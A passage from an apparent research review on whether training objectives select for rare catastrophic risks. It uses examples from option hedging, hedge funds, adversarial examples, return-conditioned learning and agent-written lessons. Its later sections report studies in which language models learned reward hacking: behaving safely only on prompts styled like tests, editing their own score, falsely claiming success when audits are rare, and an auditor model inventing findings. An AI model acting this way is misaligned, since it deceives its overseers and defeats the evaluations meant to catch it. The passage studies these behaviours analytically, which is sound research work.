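The model has no training sample. Carlson and Doyle suggest that a forester might know the spark probabilities from the history of past fires, but both papers then treat those probabilities as exact. If the history were short, some regions would have no recorded sparks, and a forester who took the spark probability there to be zero would build no firebreaks in those regions. This is the same error as concluding from a disaster-free sample that backups are a waste of time. Newman and colleagues touch on the amount of experience when they suggest that natural selection might simply maximize yield, but that over long time-scales it might favor designs that withstand rare events.

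### Networks that hedge and networks that gamble

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a fixed date. If the share ends up above that price, the bank that sold the option owes the difference. The bank can hedge by owning some of the shares, which gain value as the amount it owes grows. In the standard method, *delta hedging*, the bank holds half a share per option if the option's price rises by 50 cents when the share rises by a dollar, and it adjusts the amount as conditions change. In *deep hedging*, a neural network sets how many shares to hold, and RL trains it to minimize some measure of loss.

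Many researchers use CVaR as that measure, with a *confidence level* that determines how many of the worst outcomes count. At 95%, CVaR is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. At 50% it is the average over the worst half, and at 1% it is the average over the worst 99%, which is almost an ordinary average. Gains count as negative losses, so a low level rewards profits as well as penalizing losses.

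Suppose a gamble gains 2 in 96 cases out of 100 and loses 20 in the other four. The worst half of its outcomes consists of the four losses and 46 of the gains, which average a gain of 0.24, so at a level of 50% the gamble scores better than doing nothing. At 95%, only the four losses and one gain count, and the gamble scores an average loss of 15.6.

François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, trained networks at eight confidence levels to hedge an option priced at 3.16 on a share priced at 100. Training used 400,000 simulated price paths of 63 trading days each, from a model fitted to the S&P 500 stock index. For the test, they used 100,000 new paths from the same model. To isolate what the networks had added to the standard method, they subtracted the delta hedge's position from the network's position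 each day. What remains is a side bet that needs no money up front. These are the results for six of the levels:

| Confidence level | Outcomes that count | Average profit of the side bet | Rank correlation with the delta hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Worst 99% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 20% | Worst 80% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 50% | Worst 50% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 85% | Worst 15% | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| 90% | Worst 10% | −0.23 | 0.96 |
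| 95% | Worst 5% | −0.37 | 0.97 |

At levels of 50% and below, the networks had largely stopped hedging, and their positions had little to do with the delta hedge. The side bet earned an average of 43% of the option's price, but its profits had a very fat left tail, so it sometimes lost a great deal. The profit probably came from holding extra shares, since the simulated share rose by about 0.06% a day on average while borrowing cost about 0.01%. At 85% and above, the networks followed the delta hedge closely with some refinements, and the side bet lost a little on average.

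A developer who looked only at the scores would have preferred the networks that risked rare large losses. The network trained at 1% beat the delta hedge by 1.37 on the measure it was trained to minimize, while the network trained at 95% beat it by only 0.12.

A lack of bad outcomes in training does not explain the gambling. Every network trained on the same number of paths from the same market, and the worst outcomes counted toward the score at every level. The network at 95%, which hedged, learned from fewer outcomes because its score counted only the worst 5%. Distribution shift doesn't explain the gambling either, because the test paths came from the same market model as the training paths. François and colleagues report a single result for each level and don't say how much it varies with the seed. But all five networks at 50% or below gambled and all three at 85% or above hedged, so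 chance probably doesn't explain the difference.

The change in behavior was abrupt. The breeders' selection formula suggests that exposure should rise steadily with the premium, but the side bet earned almost exactly the same profit at every level from 1% to 50%, and none at 85%. The study's limit on borrowing may have kept the gambling networks from betting more. Nobody tried a level between 50% and 85%, so it is unknown where in that range the behavior changed. An experiment that compared only 1% with 50% would have found no effect of the objective, even though the objective was the cause.

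A more direct test would remove the profit from gambling and keep the confidence level the same. François and colleagues discuss a 2021 method by Buehler and colleagues that adjusts the probabilities in the simulated market until it contains no *statistical arbitrage*, a costless bet that the risk measure scores as better than doing nothing. François and colleagues suspect that this adjustment might not be enough. At the 50% confidence level, the side bet has a CVaR of 0.07, slightly worse than doing nothing, so it isn't formally a statistical arbitrage, but the network still makes it as part of its overall position.

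In *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025), François, Gauthier and colleagues looked for speculation in a later system and found none. These networks hedged a more complicated contract, which pays out on large price moves in either direction, and could trade an option as well as the share. The side bet scored worse than doing nothing in every test, and the networks' option positions were almost uncorrelated with the average profit from holding the option (−0.001 to −0.006).

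This agrees with the earlier result, but it is weak evidence that deep hedging is safe in general. The researchers tested only the 95% confidence level, at which the earlier networks had not gambled either. To discourage speculation, they also penalized a network during training whenever its shortfall exceeded the value of its starting portfolio. They were worried about doubling strategies, in which a trader raises the stake after each loss to win the money back. These usually succeed but occasionally lose enormous sums. The researchers did not report the speculation test without the penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty made a difference.

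The October 2026 study of extreme losses in hedging, *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, trained networks at a confidence level of 99.9% on 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 training paths. More paths brought no clear improvement in either ordinary or extreme conditions.

All four samples contained the extreme events, so this result doesn't show that finite samples matter little. The danger came from sudden jumps in the share price, which happened once every ten years on average. About 2.5% of the 63-day paths contained a jump, which amounts to more than 1,200 paths in the smallest sample. The jumps would have to be thousands of times rarer before a sample of that size was likely to contain none.

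The same study shows that changing the training objective can be a misleading test of what caused the losses. On 100,000 ordinary paths, networks trained on directly measured CVaR and networks trained with extreme value theory both made an average profit of 1.31. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, the average loss was 17.49 with the direct measure and 10.03 with extreme value theory.

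Using extreme value theory reduced the exposure, even though the direct measure had not rewarded gambling. At a level of 99.9%, the direct measure gives no credit for profits on ordinary paths, so training had no premium to select for. The networks trained on it apparently learned less about extreme losses because so few examples counted, so their additional losses were ordinary brittleness. A fall in exposure after a change of objective is therefore evidence of a premium only if the change does not give the learner more information about the danger. Raising the confidence level in the 2024 experiment met this condition because it reduced that information.

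### What hedge funds own and what they report

The forest and the 2024 hedging experiment show that an objective can select for exposure to rare large losses by giving them little weight, even when the optimizer has ample information about them. Neither shows the separate effect of a limited sample, because the forester knew every spark probability and the networks trained on hundreds of thousands of paths. Hedge funds are private investment funds whose managers usually take a share of the profits. Their situation is closer to the deployment agent's, because investors often judge them on a few years of returns, which may not include a crash.

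Suppose a fund sells insurance against a stock market crash, in the form of put options that pay the buyer if the market falls far below its current level. The fund collects a small payment every month and owes nothing unless the market falls that far. Over three calm years, its returns could look just like those of a skilled manager who takes no such risk. A list of the fund's trades would reveal the difference on the first day. The equivalent for the deployment agent is its command log, which shows every skipped backup long before any data is lost.

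Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2017), in *Tail risk in hedge funds*, studied 6,281 funds that invested mainly in stocks between 1996 and 2012. They measured tail risk from the funds' reported returns, then used disclosed holdings to trace its source. Their measure is the product of two numbers calculated over 24 months. The first is the share of the market's two worst months that were also among the fund's two worst. The second is the fund's average loss in its two worst months divided by the market's average loss in its two worst. In 2007 and 2008, for example, the market's two worst months were September and October 2008. A fund with the same two worst months, and losses half as large as the market's, would have a tail risk of 0.5. The average across all funds and months was 0.38.

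Funds with the highest tail risk earned 4.68% a year more than funds with none, after adjusting for several standard sources of return. In October 2008 they did worse by 16.81 percentage points, about three and a half years of that advantage. The comparison with the deployment agent is limited because the 4.68% is an average over the whole period, including crashes. Unlike skipping backups, which loses points on average, taking this risk left investors ahead on average. Some of them may also have accepted it knowingly.

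US rules require large investment firms to disclose many of their stock and option holdings every quarter. Agarwal and colleagues matched these filings to 793 hedge fund firms. Firms holding stocks that tended to crash along with the market had higher tail risk themselves. A one-standard-deviation increase in the stocks' tail risk went with a 0.07 increase in the firm's. Firms that held put options, a form of insurance, had lower tail risk. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of stocks on which a firm held puts went with a 0.13 decrease in its tail risk.

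But the filings cover only what a firm owns, so they omit put options it has sold, even though selling puts is the most direct way to take on the risk of a crash. Agarwal and colleagues had to infer this exposure by measuring how closely a fund's returns resembled those from selling puts. A one-standard-deviation increase in this resemblance was associated with a 0.26 increase in tail risk, the largest association among the trading strategies they examined. This doesn't prove that a fund sold any puts, since other ways of trading can produce similar returns.

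Some evidence suggests that managers understood their exposure. Between March and October 2008, the average firm went from holding puts on about four stocks to about six. Firms also moved away from the stocks most likely to crash. In October the tail risk of their stock holdings was 1.11, but it would have been 1.19 if they had kept their March portfolios. The reduction is small, but hard to explain if nobody saw the danger.

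*Tail risk and hedge fund returns* (2012) reports that many of the funds that did worst in the 1998 crisis were again among the worst in 2008, and treats this as a preliminary sign that exposure to extreme losses persists. A strategy that earns well between crashes would produce this pattern, but so would a manager who never learned to recognize a dangerous market. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show whether the funds were selected for hidden risk or failed because conditions were unfamiliar.

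If managers take these risks because of how they are paid, tail risk should be higher where they have more pay to gain. A typical manager in the sample received 20% of the profits but did not have to cover the same share of the losses, which makes large bets attractive. Agarwal and colleagues measured each manager's incentive as the expected change in pay, in dollars, when the fund's value changes by 1%. When this incentive was one standard deviation stronger, tail risk was higher by 0.046, or about 12% of the average. The percentage fee by itself did not predict higher tail risk, perhaps because the same percentage can mean very different amounts of money. Tail risk was also higher in funds that had recently done badly, which fits with managers gambling to recover.

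These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. Risky funds tend to earn more in calm periods and may grow as a result, which increases what their managers stand to gain. The study measured incentives a month before tail risk, but it based each estimate of tail risk on 24 months of returns, nearly all from before it measured the incentives. Managers who like risk may also seek out contracts that reward it.

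The study's best evidence of causation comes from the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. The investment bank had been the main broker and a source of funding for some hedge funds. Agarwal and colleagues compared 39 of these funds with similar funds that used other brokers. In the year before the bankruptcy, the two groups had about the same tail risk (0.39 and 0.45). In the following year, tail risk rose to 0.82 in the funds that had relied on Lehman and to 0.57 in the others. A year later the groups were again about equal. Some of the funds' exposure to the crash therefore came from their broker's failure, for which no manager had been financially rewarded.

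## Adversarial examples: errors of the classifier or features it learned because they paid

Image classifiers are programs that learn from labeled photographs to name what a new photograph shows. Researchers can edit a classifier's training data, train again and compare the results, which is impossible with hedge funds. They did this in a dispute about *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. The alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice, so a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, but the classifier labels it "frog".

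To make an adversarial example, an attacker calculates how to change each pixel to push the classifier toward a target label, such as "frog". The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats both steps, keeping the total change below a limit.

Researchers had mostly regarded adversarial examples as defects, caused by the huge number of possible images or by chance patterns in the training data. If so, better training might remove them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued instead that classifiers fail because they rely on patterns that training rewarded. Their classifiers are small by current standards, but a 2026 study repeated the main experiments with similar results.

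### Useful patterns that break easily

A *feature*, for Ilyas and colleagues, is any number that a program can calculate from an image. Suppose there are two classes, cats (y = +1) and dogs (y = −1). A feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is *robust* if it still tends to agree after the worst alteration δ that the limit allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

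For example, suppose an attacker can change any feature's value by at most 0.1. A feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, perhaps based on the shape of the ears, keeps its sign. A feature based on a faint texture might equal 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. It is useful because it identifies unaltered images just as well, but *non-robust* because the attacker can reverse its sign.

Ordinary training makes "no distinction" between robust and fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues put it, because it rewards only correct answers on unaltered images. A classifier will learn fragile features if they help it give those answers.

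### The relabeling experiment

To test whether fragile features help, Ilyas and colleagues separated them from the features a person can see. They first trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then altered each training image until this classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and changed the label to match. For example, a dog image altered toward "frog" was labelled "frog", although it still looked like a dog. Finally, they trained a new classifier from scratch on only these altered images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

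In one version, they chose the wrong class at random for each image. In the other, every class had a fixed wrong class, so that all dogs became "frogs", for example. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs grouped into broad classes. The new classifiers labeled these percentages of normal test images correctly:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
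|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered toward a random class and relabeled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered toward a fixed class and relabeled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. In the fixed version, a classifier that learned from the visible content would do worse, since it would label every dog a frog. Only the faint alterations connected the training images to the right answers. The new classifier was right on 43.7% of unaltered images, so the patterns in the alterations must also occur in normal photographs and indicate the class there, rather than exploiting only quirks of the first classifier.

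The random version is weaker evidence. Altering a dog toward "frog" may add faint visible frog features, and with random labels no other visible features consistently predict the class, so a new classifier could learn from the faint ones. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple classifier that could use only robust features. Its accuracy on normal images was 23.5% after training on the random version, well above guessing, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed version. The fixed version therefore seems free of this problem.

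*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raised a different objection. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, collected the 18,768 training images it mislabeled, and trained a new classifier on only those images with those wrong labels. The new classifier was right on 49.7% of normal test images, although nobody had altered the training images. A trained classifier's labels carry information about what it has learned, including its robust features. So perhaps the relabeled images passed on the first classifier's general skill, and the fragile patterns contributed little.

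Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a new classifier can't become accurate this way unless what it learns is useful on normal images. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the useful part was fragile. Their better argument came from an experiment by another critic.

### Adversarial examples with nothing useful in them

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) looked for alterations that would fool one classifier and no others. Nakkiran trained ten more classifiers of the same design from different seeds, then altered each image so that the target classifier gave the wrong answer while the other ten still gave the right one. These alterations fooled the target as reliably as ordinary ones did, but they fooled a newly trained classifier 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary alterations.

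Nakkiran repeated the fixed version of the relabeling experiment. A classifier trained on images with ordinary alterations was right on 33.2% of normal images. One trained on images with the new kind was right on 2.8% and gave 70.8% the shifted label, calling dogs frogs, for example. It had learned from what the images visibly showed because the alterations contained nothing else useful to learn. The result also answers most of Wallace's objection. These labels also matched a trained classifier's answers, so if such labels were enough to pass on its skill, the second classifier should have gained that skill too.

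Both kinds of adversarial examples therefore exist. Engstrom and colleagues agreed and said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs.

Nakkiran also built a case in which the data contained no fragile patterns. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones. The pixels had a little noise, and one label in ten was wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

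Nakkiran classes this as a bug, because the vulnerability comes with no gain on new images. But training scored the network on the 10,000 training images, and memorizing the wrong labels raised that score. Engstrom and colleagues note that the vulnerability does not appear without wrong labels or overfitting. Training therefore did select for it, by the definition of selected-for exposure. A behavior can raise the training score without helping on new data, and the relabeling test would miss such a behavior because it uses new images.

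### What the fragile patterns are worth

A feature can predict the class by itself and still add nothing to a classifier that already uses the visible features. Measuring how much the fragile patterns add therefore requires a comparison with a classifier that doesn't use them. *Adversarial training* produces an approximation of such a classifier by altering the images during training to fool it as it learns, so that fragile patterns stop being reliable.

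*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one of the same design on 50,000 unaltered photographs from the standard ImageNet collection. The ordinary classifier was right on 76.15% of them and the adversarially trained one on about 70.4%. Only the ordinary classifier was right on 10.0% of the images, and only the adversarially trained one on 4.28%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ordinary classifier's errors on the second group to fragile patterns that point to the wrong class. Chance probably explains part of both groups, since D'Amour and colleagues found that two ordinary classifiers of this design disagree on 16% of ImageNet images even when only their random seeds differ. Chance is unlikely to explain the 5.7-point gap in overall accuracy, because accuracy varied between those seeds by only about 0.1 points.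 The gap is a rough estimate of how much accuracy the ordinary classifier gains from fragile patterns, because adversarial training may also reduce accuracy in other ways.

How much fragile features help a network depends on what it is trained to do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images that contained only fragile features, extracted from an ordinary classifier. On one dataset, a network trained to classify reached 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with full images, while a network trained to remove noise from images reached 14.1%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%.

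To show that a classifier is vulnerable because training rewarded it for using fragile features, someone has to remove that reward and train again. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by building a version of the training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained classifier. A new classifier trained on this set in the ordinary way was much harder to fool.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test, allowing the attacker to change each color value by up to three steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The new classifier was right on 42.2% of the altered images, compared with 3.4% for a classifier trained on a similar set built from the features of an ordinary classifier. This is close to the comparison that defines selected-for exposure, because the training method was the same and only the usefulness of the fragile patterns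 differed.

The protection had limits. With changes of up to eight steps, the new classifier was right on only 2.0% of images, compared with 61.6% for a classifier that was itself adversarially trained. Crawford and colleagues found that most of the successful attacks at this strength still exploited fragile features, which the filtering had not completely removed. The remaining vulnerability is therefore not evidence of a separate defect.

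### How much of each kind

Crawford and colleagues also measured how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. For each classifier they attacked, they trained four others that differed only in seed. They then scored each successful alteration by how much it changed the answers of those four. A score of 1 means that the change was as large as the typical difference between real images of the two classes, such as a dog and a frog. A score near 0 means that the alteration exploited a quirk of one classifier, which they call an adversarial bug. This table shows the percentage of successful alterations that scored below 0.10:

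| Largest change per color value | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 steps | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 steps | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 steps | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most adversarial examples are bugs when the attacker can change very little, but almost none are when larger changes are possible. The proportion depends on the attack and on the cutoff. If only scores below 0.01 count as bugs, the share at one step falls from 64.3% to 23.1%. Crawford and colleagues think bugs and features probably lie on a spectrum.

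The two kinds also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware training, which favors networks whose errors stay low when their parameters change slightly, made bugs less common but left fragile features as easy to manipulate as before. The average alteration needed had size 0.38 with or without this training. Adversarial training raised that figure to 1.61.

### Fifty classifiers that differ only in seed

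Crawford and colleagues' method assumes that classifiers trained from different seeds share what they learned from the data and differ in their quirks. D'Amour and colleagues used the same idea, without an attacker, to look for underspecified failures, which vary from run to run. In 2020 they trained 50 classifiers on ImageNet with different seeds. The classifiers' accuracy on normal test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large.

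Differences like these suggest that the score did not determine the behavior. All 50 classifiers scored almost the same, so those that coped badly with pixelation could hardly have had an advantage over those that coped well. If coping badly had raised the score much, the classifiers with the highest ordinary scores should also have done worst on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation, although they could easily have missed a weak one because the ordinary scores were so close together.

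They found similar variation in how much language models relied on a shortcut. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are, and the versions agreed with human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). But the versions varied widely in how strongly their judgments linked professions with the gender more common in them, with correlations to US employment figures from about 0.3 to 0.7. Since versions that used the shortcut so differently scored about equally well, it can't have added much to the score.

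But the seeds explain only the differences between runs. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by about 56 points, to 19.7%, while the seed changed a run's accuracy by only a few points either way. The shared drop could have occurred because training rewarded reliance on fine detail that pixelation destroys, or simply because the runs lacked pixelated images.

Failures can match even in detail across random seeds because of shared data. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks on an artificial task in which the right answer was always the class with the most evidence. The networks had to represent more classes than they had internal dimensions, so the representations overlapped, and an attacker could change a network's answer by adding evidence for seemingly unrelated classes. When the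 evidence for each class varied independently, the overlaps differed from seed to seed, and an attack designed for one network worked on another 5% of the time. The rate rose to 33% when evidence for the classes tended to appear in pairs, and to 98% when evidence was correlated across all the classes.

The rule for the right answer was the same throughout, but 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples when a network had as many dimensions as classes. So the vulnerability came from having too few dimensions. Correlations in the data determined whether every run had the same weak points, and the scoring method of Crawford and colleagues would probably count such shared weak points as learned features.

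Architecture can also make every run vulnerable. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves that several kinds of image network very probably have adversarial examples while their parameters are still random, before training could have selected for the weakness. The proof doesn't imply that the same altered image would fool every such network.

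A comparison of agents trained from different random seeds has to check whether they fail in the same situations, as well as how often they fail. If every version of the deployment agent loses data equally often but in different deployments, that is weak evidence that they share a habit. The evidence is stronger if every version skips the backup in the same deployments, though shared training data could still explain this even if training gave no extra reward for skipping it.

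### From images to agents

Developers of agents can copy the central step of the relabeling experiment by isolating the suspected source of gain and testing whether it improves performance by itself. For the deployment agent, they could intercept its commands so that it always skips the backup in one set of test deployments and always makes it in another, with everything else the same. The difference in ordinary score would be the gain from skipping the backup. They would still need to retrain the agent without that reward to find out whether the habit depends on it, as Ilyas and colleagues did with their filtered images.

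The objections from 2019 also apply to agents. Suppose the developers trained a new agent on records of successful deployments in which the first agent skipped the backup. The new agent would learn the first one's general skill along with the shortcut, so a high score would be weak evidence that the shortcut raises the score.

Accuracy under attack measures what an opponent can achieve by searching for an alteration that works, so it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. One classifier that Crawford and colleagues tested was right on 94.1% of normal images but only 0.7% of those altered by up to eight steps. The deployment agent encounters corrupted installations by chance, not because someone searched for its weak point, so its exposure depends on how often they occur.

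Fragile patterns may also cause errors when there is no attacker, on up to 4.28% of the photographs that Zhang and colleagues tested. But errors this common show up in any reasonably large sample and lower the score, unlike the deployment agent's rare disasters.

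## Training experiments on luck and hidden shortcuts

A training method that copies only the attempts that turned out well can hide losses that are common in its data. Several experiments with agents test this effect of luck, and others test whether RL teaches shortcuts that the score doesn't penalize. Each addresses part of the claim that training selects for hidden catastrophic risk.

### Copying the winners of a gamble

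*Return-conditioned learning* trains a network on records of past episodes. The network learns to predict the agent's action from the situation and the total reward the agent went on to earn in that episode, called the *return*. After training, a developer specifies a high return, and the network outputs the actions that went with that return in the records. The best-known version is the Decision Transformer.

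*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this fails in a task with one decision and three actions. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of them pays 1 half the time and loses an average of 6 otherwise, so its overall average is −2.5. The other never pays exactly 1. The records contain all three actions equally often.

Suppose the developer asks for a return of 1. Two-thirds of the records with that return come from the safe action, and one-third come from the first gamble when it happened to win. The network copies these proportions, so its average return is

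(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

Always taking the safe action would have given a reward of 1. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. When Paster and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on this task, its best average reward was −0.02. A method that estimates each action's value, and so includes the losses, averaged 1.

The records included the gamble's losses, but selecting episodes by return removed them. The deployment agent's sample lacks disasters because they are rare. In both cases, the dangerous action looks safe in the data the learner trains on.

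However, the experiment does not show training making a gamble more common. The losing gamble made up a third of the records and a third of the network's choices. Its best outcome was no better than the safe action's, so copying the winners only failed to remove it.

To remedy this, Paster and colleagues sorted episodes into groups that differ in what the agent did but not in how lucky it was, and trained on each group's average return. This gave an average return of 1 on the gambling task. On the puzzle game 2048, where the best possible average is 1, it gave 0.81, compared with 0.57 for ordinary return conditioning.

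### When copying success is safe

Developers often train language models on the models' own successful attempts, so it matters when this is safe. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that if success is a yes-or-no matter, copying the actions from successful episodes exactly never lowers the success rate. For a single decision, the rule is

new probability of an action = old probability × (success rate with that action ÷ overall success rate)

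If success in the gambling task means a return of exactly 1, the safe action always succeeds, one gamble succeeds half the time and the other never does, so the overall success rate is 50%. Copying the successes raises it to 83%. A second round of copying, using new episodes from the trained policy, would cut the remaining gamble's share of actions from a third to a fifth. The two papers are consistent because Paster and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best possible one, while Russo compares it with the policy that produced the data.

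Russo also proves that the method changes the policy only to the extent that the choice of action affects the success rate. If one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the agent starts by choosing them equally often, one round raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement.

This caution makes the method nearly useless against rare disasters. Suppose the deployment agent skips half its backups, and success means installing the software without losing data. Deployments with a backup always succeed, and those without one succeed 99.99% of the time. One round of copying lowers the probability of skipping from 50% to 49.9975%. The change is in the right direction, but random variation between samples would be much larger.

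The result is much worse if success means a high score. Russo warns that setting a score threshold can speed up improvement but risks optimizing for the wrong thing. Suppose every deployment with a backup scores the same, and the company trains only on deployments that score at least 1 point more. In all of those, the agent skipped the backup and avoided disaster. After one round of copying, the agent never makes a backup. The share of deployments that pass the threshold rises from about 50% to 99.99%, consistent with Russo's theorem, while the average score falls by 1.5 points. Here the premium does determine what the agent learns, even with an unlimited sample.

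### Lessons that agents write after good and bad luck

Agents can also learn from luck without changes to their parameters. Many agents write notes after a task and read them before the next one. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether such notes let chance outcomes influence later decisions.

Nakayashiki wrote 256 scenarios, each with a recurring task and two tools for doing it. A log of the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool showed that the better one had succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. In a scripted previous run, an agent had used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the outcome, either a success or a temporary error. A language model wrote a lesson from that run. The same model then started a fresh session, with the log, the result of the previous run and one note, and named the tool it would use next. Eleven models gave 90,084 answers. This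 table shows how often they chose the worse tool:

| Previous run | With the lesson from that run | With a lesson from the opposite outcome | With an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

When the better tool failed by chance, the lesson from that failure made models far more likely to abandon it. Nakayashiki estimates this effect at +0.112, after subtracting the changes that also occur with an irrelevant note. The lesson from a chance success with the worse tool had almost no effect (+0.002 by the same measure).

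An agent will drift toward hidden danger only if lucky successes make it more likely to choose the risky option. The deployment agent, for example, would have to skip a backup, see nothing go wrong and conclude that backups are unnecessary. Nakayashiki found almost no such effect, but did find that bad luck can make a model less likely to choose a sound option.

The result for lucky successes is reassuring only in a narrow setting, because every model had a log in which the worse tool failed at least 30% of the time. A log of the deployment agent's work would probably show that skipping the backup had succeeded every time and saved a few minutes. Nakayashiki did not test a tool whose record made it look more reliable than it was.

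Some of the choices after a chance failure may also have been reasonable. The effect was +0.181 in the half of the scenarios where a recent failure could have been a sign that the tool was currently broken. It was only +0.042 in the other half, where the log included a statement that failures were independent.

The models also differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading a lesson from a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. The way the lessons were written may partly explain the worse choices. After a failure, Nakayashiki instructed the model to work out why the run had failed and how to prevent it. When he used the same instruction after both successes and failures and allowed the model to recommend no change, the average rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1%.

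### The hot stove effect

Jerker Denrell and James March described a related pattern in 2001, which they called the *hot stove effect* after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. A learner stops choosing an option after a bad experience with it, and so never finds out whether that experience was typical. After a good experience, the learner keeps choosing the option and eventually learns its real value. Mistaken pessimism therefore lasts longer than mistaken optimism, and learners tend to avoid options with variable results.

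Nakayashiki's models also avoided an option after a bad experience, but for a different reason. In the hot stove effect, learners lack information about an option because they have stopped trying it. The models had the full log, but the lesson from the bad experience sometimes influenced them more than the log did.

The hot stove effect usually makes learners more cautious. But it requires a bad experience, and nine out of ten agents that skip 1,000 backups never have a disaster. The backup itself may cause trouble more often. If the copy command fails once in 20 deployments and delays the work, most agents would have many bad experiences with backups and none with skipping them. The hot stove effect would then make them more likely to skip backups, even if skipping saved no time on an ordinary day. The experiments here do not test this possibility.

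### Shortcuts that leave normal scores intact

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, tested whether language models learn to do this without being told to cheat. It used four training environments, each with a deliberate flaw. In one, prompts that looked like tests were written in a different style from other prompts, and models learned to behave safely only when they saw the test style. In another, the reward for a summary depended on how many words it shared with a reference text, so models copied text. A third let models edit a field that held their own score. In the fourth, models reported whether their own answers were correct and were audited only occasionally, and they learned to claim success whether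 or not they had succeeded.

Models often learned these shortcuts, and their normal task scores sometimes held steady or improved as they did, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen no problem. According to IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, models found the self-grading and test-style shortcuts by chance, then used them more because they earned reward. Copying text for summaries earned reward from the start and spread for the same reason.

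The shortcuts also spread to other models trained on the first model's outputs, and some were harder to remove after RL than after imitation. It is less clear how far they carry over to new tasks. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs*, which describes a very similar study with five environments, calls them "generalizable skills". The ICML study reports transfer in "structured but limited ways", a narrower claim that is safer to rely on.

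The self-grading environment most resembles a rare disaster, because the penalty arrives only when an audit happens. But false claims may still gain points on average. Suppose a false claim earns 1 point if unchecked and loses 20 if audited. If auditors check one answer in 100, a false claim gains about 0.8 points on average, so more data would strengthen the habit. For the deployment agent, by contrast, skipping backups loses points on average, and only a small sample hides this.

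Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, show that changing the reward and the training cases can remove a shortcut. They trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. Their first two reward designs taught it to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They then rewarded it for producing the better of two investigations and included targets with no hidden bad behavior. The new reward made cheating harder, but they found that they also needed the harmless targets to keep false alarms low. This fits the prediction that a risky habit weakens when training includes cases where the habit lowers the reward.

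### Scores that ignore damage without rewarding it

A score can miss a harmful action without favoring it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examined programs that check whether agents have completed office and everyday tasks. Developers also use these programs to set rewards in RL. One task in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. When Abrich repeated the last request in a correct solution, so that one coworker was asked to pay twice, the checking program still accepted the solution.

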